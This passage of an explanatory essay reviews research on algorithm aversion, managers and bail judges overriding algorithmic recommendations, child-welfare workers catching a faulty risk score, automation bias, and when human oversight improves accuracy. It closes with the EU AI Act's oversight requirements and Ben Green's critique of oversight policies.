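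The assumption that displeasure grows with the square root of the error also predicts that people will be less inclined to choose algorithms when outcomes are hard to predict. If the algorithm is off by 1 and the human by 4, the displeasures are 1 and 2. If the task is so uncertain that they are off by 16 and 19, the displeasures are 4 and 4.36. The algorithm's error is 3 units smaller in both cases, but the difference in displeasure shrinks from 1 to 0.36.

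Dietvorst and Bharti tested these ideas in nine studies with 4,820 people. In one experiment described in Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, participants would pay more to upgrade to a model with a higher chance of a perfect forecast than to other models with the same average performance and expected earnings. Holding earnings equal matters because pay rules in this field often favour near-perfect forecasts. In Logg and colleagues' version of the airline task, an exact answer earned $1 and one that was 6 ranks off earned 10 cents, but anything worse earned nothing, however large the error.

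Other participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that always followed the best possible strategy. As the researchers made the outcome less predictable, more people chose their own forecasts. This happened even among people who recognised that the algorithm was better on average, because they thought their own forecasts had a better chance of being perfect.

Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, reports 16 studies in which people behaved as though being right mattered more than limiting the size of their errors. For example, they tended to predict the most likely outcome. If a random number generator produces whole numbers from 0 to 5, with a median of 4 and 5 the most common result, guessing 4 minimises the average absolute error, but guessing 5 gives the best chance of being exactly right. Dietvorst suggests several possible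 causes, including that people remember forecasts simply as right or wrong and that they have experience of contests that reward only the winner, but does not try to establish which causes are responsible.

There is good evidence for diminishing sensitivity, but it does not fully explain the 2015 results, because even participants who had watched the model thought it was more likely than the human to make a perfect forecast. In Study 3b, however, watching the model roughly halved the lead that participants expected it to have over the human in perfect forecasts, which could explain part of its loss of support.

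### Errors by generative AI

Most of this research used algorithms that produce a number. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) studied a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Their 577 participants watched it attempt ten diagrams from prompts attributed to a hypothetical user. It failed on one, three or five of them, depending on the group.

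Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a $0.50 prize if it drew the required diagram. Each task had a random price, and participants paid it and used the tool only if they had bid at least that much. It therefore made sense to bid exactly what the chance was worth, since a higher bid risked overpaying and a lower one risked missing a good price.

| Failures seen | Average bid | Prize × success rate seen |
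|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 30% | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 50% | $0.21 | $0.25 |

Anthis and colleagues report the bids but not the last column, which is a multiplication added for comparison. The calculation assumes that people are indifferent to risk and expect the success rate they have just seen. By that standard, people bid too little at every level, but their bids fell by only 6 cents while the tool's value fell by 20 cents. They seem to have been wary of the tool from the start and then to have reacted too little to its errors, whereas algorithm aversion in the narrow sense would mean a strong reaction.

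Participants may also have bid low because they had to write their own prompts and doubted they could do it well. That doubt alone would not explain the small drop, though. Even if people expected to succeed half as often as the hypothetical user, the value of a try would still have fallen by 10 cents. Participants also chose only between using the tool and keeping their money, with no human forecaster as an alternative, so their bids cannot show whether they would have forgiven a person more readily.

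Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, because a tool that fails where a human would succeed is hard to predict. The average bids were $0.23 after easy failures and $0.25 after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But in an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid significantly less after five easy failures than after five hard ones.

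## Overriding algorithms at work and overseeing AI

In the 2015 and 2018 experiments, participants had no information about a case that the model lacked. Managers, judges and caseworkers often know more than the algorithm, and they have careers and reputations at stake. Many can overrule it whenever they like, and several research teams have used records of their decisions to work out whether they should.

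### Hiring managers and bail judges

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li followed 15 firms that adopted an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they preferred. Turnover was expensive because the median worker left after 99 days and spent the first several weeks in paid training. After a location introduced the test, its new hires stayed about 25% longer.

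The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone over an applicant with a better rating. They compared managers at the same location, using data on 91,000 hires by 445 managers. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, their hires stayed 6–7% less time. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more exceptions should have ended up with better hires.

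The data do not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined looks the same as a manager who ignored the greens. But the result held when the researchers looked only at applicant pools with enough greens to fill every vacancy. When managers hired red applicants as exceptions, greens and yellows from the same pool who were hired in a later month stayed 12–14% longer than the reds. The data also include output per hour for about a quarter of all hires, and Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that managers were giving up tenure to get more productive workers.

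Bail decisions are harder to evaluate, because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of pretrial misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

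The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so the judges faced similar defendants, but they released different shares of them. The researchers used that variation to estimate how much misconduct there would be if everyone below a given risk score went free. They could then compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a judge who is more lenient than the algorithm will see more misconduct even if the judge is no worse at judging risk.

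On average, the judges' choices led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the worse ones to demographic factors such as race. The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the good ones reliably, so a policy of letting only them override the algorithm would be hard to carry out.

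### Catching a faulty score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced more encouraging evidence. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on administrative records. The tool also flagged the riskiest cases, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to leave a flagged case uninvestigated. The county later discovered that the tool had misread some inputs, often recording a zero instead of a count of past events, so some families' scores were too high or too low.

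*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with recalculated ones for 11,802 calls. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the rest. The results supported the workers' decisions, as more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other cases they investigated.

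Workers were worse at catching errors in the other direction. They investigated 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of the cases flagged by mistake.

The workers could catch errors because they had heard the call and could look up the correct inputs in the county's records. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who start after its introduction would do as well.

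This result is consistent with the bail study, because the judges were compared with a working algorithm and the hotline workers had a faulty one. The workers' decisions followed the correct score more closely than the displayed score. This is good evidence that they could spot bad inputs, but not that they could predict better than the tool when it worked. A record that contradicts the score is much like Meehl's broken leg, an obvious fact that the formula missed.

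### Reasons for an override

A record of decisions does not show why people overrode an algorithm, so a harmful override is not always evidence of algorithm aversion. A person may have information the algorithm lacks, wrongly think they do, or have other goals. For example, child-welfare hotline workers consider more than risk, and may reasonably decline to investigate a family that was recently investigated. Other goals are a less likely explanation in the bail study, because judges there were legally supposed to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar across types of misconduct and groups of defendants.

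Fear of blame can push people to follow an algorithm or to override it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the economist Alex Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. Albright suggests that the recommendation protects judges from blame if the defendant reoffends. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain defendants, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed. People may therefore follow an algorithm more often without trusting it more.

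These studies also do not record whether people had seen the algorithm err, so they cannot test for aversion in the narrow sense. The closest evidence comes from the 2023 bail study. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence, the weaker judges detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases. They may have lost faith in the algorithm's recommendations to release, or feared being responsible for another such case.

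### More use, less accuracy

An experiment can rule out some of these motives. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) gave 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, the mathematics-test task from the 2018 experiments. Participants chose between a statistical model's estimates and another person's, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the estimates unchanged, while the other could adjust them freely.

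When people could not adjust the model's estimates, they chose the model 66% of the time. Letting them adjust the estimates raised this share by 7 percentage points. It also slightly increased the average error, from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles, even though human review is supposed to reduce error.

Participants intervened often enough, changing 63% of the model's estimates, but they didn't focus on the worst ones. They adjusted 60% of the estimates that were off by 26 percentiles or more and 64% of the rest, and they made smaller changes to the bad ones. Participants received no feedback and, unlike the Allegheny workers, had no information about each case beyond what the model had, so a large error usually looked like any other estimate.

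### Accepting wrong answers

An overseer can also fail by intervening too little. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output even though the available evidence shows it is wrong. The error can be an omission, when a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, or a commission, when a person acts on a bad recommendation. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) mentions lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented, though they could have looked the cases up.

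In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how well people review AI suggestions. Their 2,784 participants checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers controlled which suggestions were wrong. Some participants only had to flag an error, while others also had to correct it. The extra work made people accept more wrong suggestions. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect.

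People's attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than anything else the researchers measured. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably and were more accurate overall, whereas those who liked automation tended to over-rely on it. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so some other trait that goes along with scepticism may explain the more careful checking. Scepticism would lose people money in the airline-passenger task, but it seems to help when they can look up the answer in a table.

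### How good an overseer has to be

For yes-or-no decisions, simple arithmetic shows when oversight improves accuracy. Suppose that a system is right with probability *a*. The overseer corrects a share *c* of its errors and overturns a share *f* of its correct outputs. With only two options, overturning a wrong answer makes it right and overturning a right answer makes it wrong, so accuracy becomes

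a + (1 − a)c − af.

Suppose an algorithm is right in a share *a* of cases, and an overseer catches a share *c* of its errors but wrongly overrides a share *f* of its correct outputs. Oversight helps only if (1 − *a*)*c* is larger than *af*, which means that *f* must be below *c*(1 − *a*)/*a*. Automation bias lowers *c*, and algorithm aversion raises *f*. The table shows how the limit on *f* changes with *a* for an overseer who catches 60% of errors.

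| System's accuracy | Errors per 1,000 decisions | Errors corrected | Largest share of correct outputs the overseer can overturn without lowering accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 300 | 180 | 25.7% |
| 90% | 100 | 60 | 6.7% |
| 99% | 10 | 6 | 0.6% |

If a system makes ten errors in 1,000 outputs, an overseer who corrects six of them but wrongly overturns seven of the 990 correct outputs adds more errors than they remove. An overseer who cannot tell good outputs from bad does much more harm. Overturning a random 10% of the outputs of a 90% accurate system lowers its accuracy to 82%.

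In other words, overriding improves accuracy only if more than half of all overrides are right. Grove and Meehl made this argument about disagreements between clinician and formula, and it also applies to a person who has already seen the formula's answer. A reviewer whose skill stays the same can improve a mediocre system but make an excellent one less accurate, so oversight becomes harder to justify on accuracy alone as systems get better.

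### What average accuracy leaves out

The formula counts every mistake equally, but missing a case of abuse is worse than needlessly checking a safe family again. If an uncorrected error is *k* times as bad as a wrongly overturned output, the limit on *f* is *k* times higher. With *k* = 20, the overseer of the 99% accurate system could wrongly overturn up to 12% of its correct outputs and still do more good than harm. This only helps if the overseer can catch the serious errors, and Sele and Chugunova's participants were worst at correcting the largest ones.

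A system can also break, for example when a data feed fails, and its accuracy on past cases is then little guide to how it will perform. A single error should worry an overseer more if the system rarely errs when it is working. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a system has broken and is now right only half the time. If it is 99% accurate when working, one error raises the chance that it has broken to 34%. If it is only 70% accurate when working, the same error raises that chance to just 1.7%.

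Forecasting tasks like those in the 2015 experiments resemble the 70% case. Misses should be expected there, and abandoning the model after a few of them is usually a mistake. But if an Allegheny worker sees a low score for a family with many past referrals, that is a sign that the inputs are wrong, probably for other families too. Workers would be sensible to stop relying on the score until someone finds the cause. We can learn little about this kind of error from experiments on algorithm aversion, because the models in them always work properly.

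People also want oversight for reasons unrelated to accuracy. A defendant may want a judge who can hear an objection, give reasons and answer for the decision. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) list a desire for agency and moral unease about judgment by algorithm among the causes of aversion. They also list faith in experts' special knowledge, ignorance of why algorithms do well, and a harsher reaction to algorithmic errors than to human ones. They warn that tax, immigration and criminal justice authorities could face serious public resistance if they rely on algorithms. They mainly want to overcome aversion where algorithms are more accurate, but they accept that algorithmic decisions may have benefits and drawbacks beyond accuracy.

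### What the law expects of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including many of those used in hiring, policing and the courts. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

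These duties do not yet apply, because a 2026 amendment postponed them. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

In a 2022 article, Ben Green of the University of Michigan reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are generally unable to perform the oversight the policies call for. Green argued that such policies also do harm, because they make flawed algorithms look safe and shift the blame from the agencies and vendors who chose them to the workers overseeing them. Green would instead require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight.

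The bail study and Sele and Chugunova's experiment support Green's pessimism, but the Allegheny study is an exception. It suggests that oversight can work when people can check the facts independently, have done the job unaided, and are allowed to disagree. Neither a right to override nor a warning about automation bias provides the first two, and Beck and colleagues' results suggest that making corrections easy may matter more than such warnings. Green therefore seems right to demand evidence in advance, even if the general claim that people are unable to oversee algorithms is too strong.

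Letting people adjust a forecast slightly can make them accept an algorithm without giving them much control over it. In the 2018 experiments, the right to move a forecast by 2 percentiles was enough to win people over. That right is harmless, and even useful, if the model is good and people would otherwise ignore it. But it does not let them fix a forecast that is 40 percentiles off, which is the sort of failure that oversight is meant to catch. Small adjustments are also impossible in yes-or-no decisions such as bail.

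An organisation that wants its staff or the public to accept an algorithm therefore has a reason to offer them a little control, whether or not that improves the decisions. Sele and Chugunova asked participants how often a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions. The average answer was 75 on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always), though the human monitors in the same experiment had made the forecasts worse. The Allegheny workers had more substantial control. Even when the tool flagged a case for mandatory investigation, they and their supervisors could decide against investigating, and did so in about a third of flagged cases.
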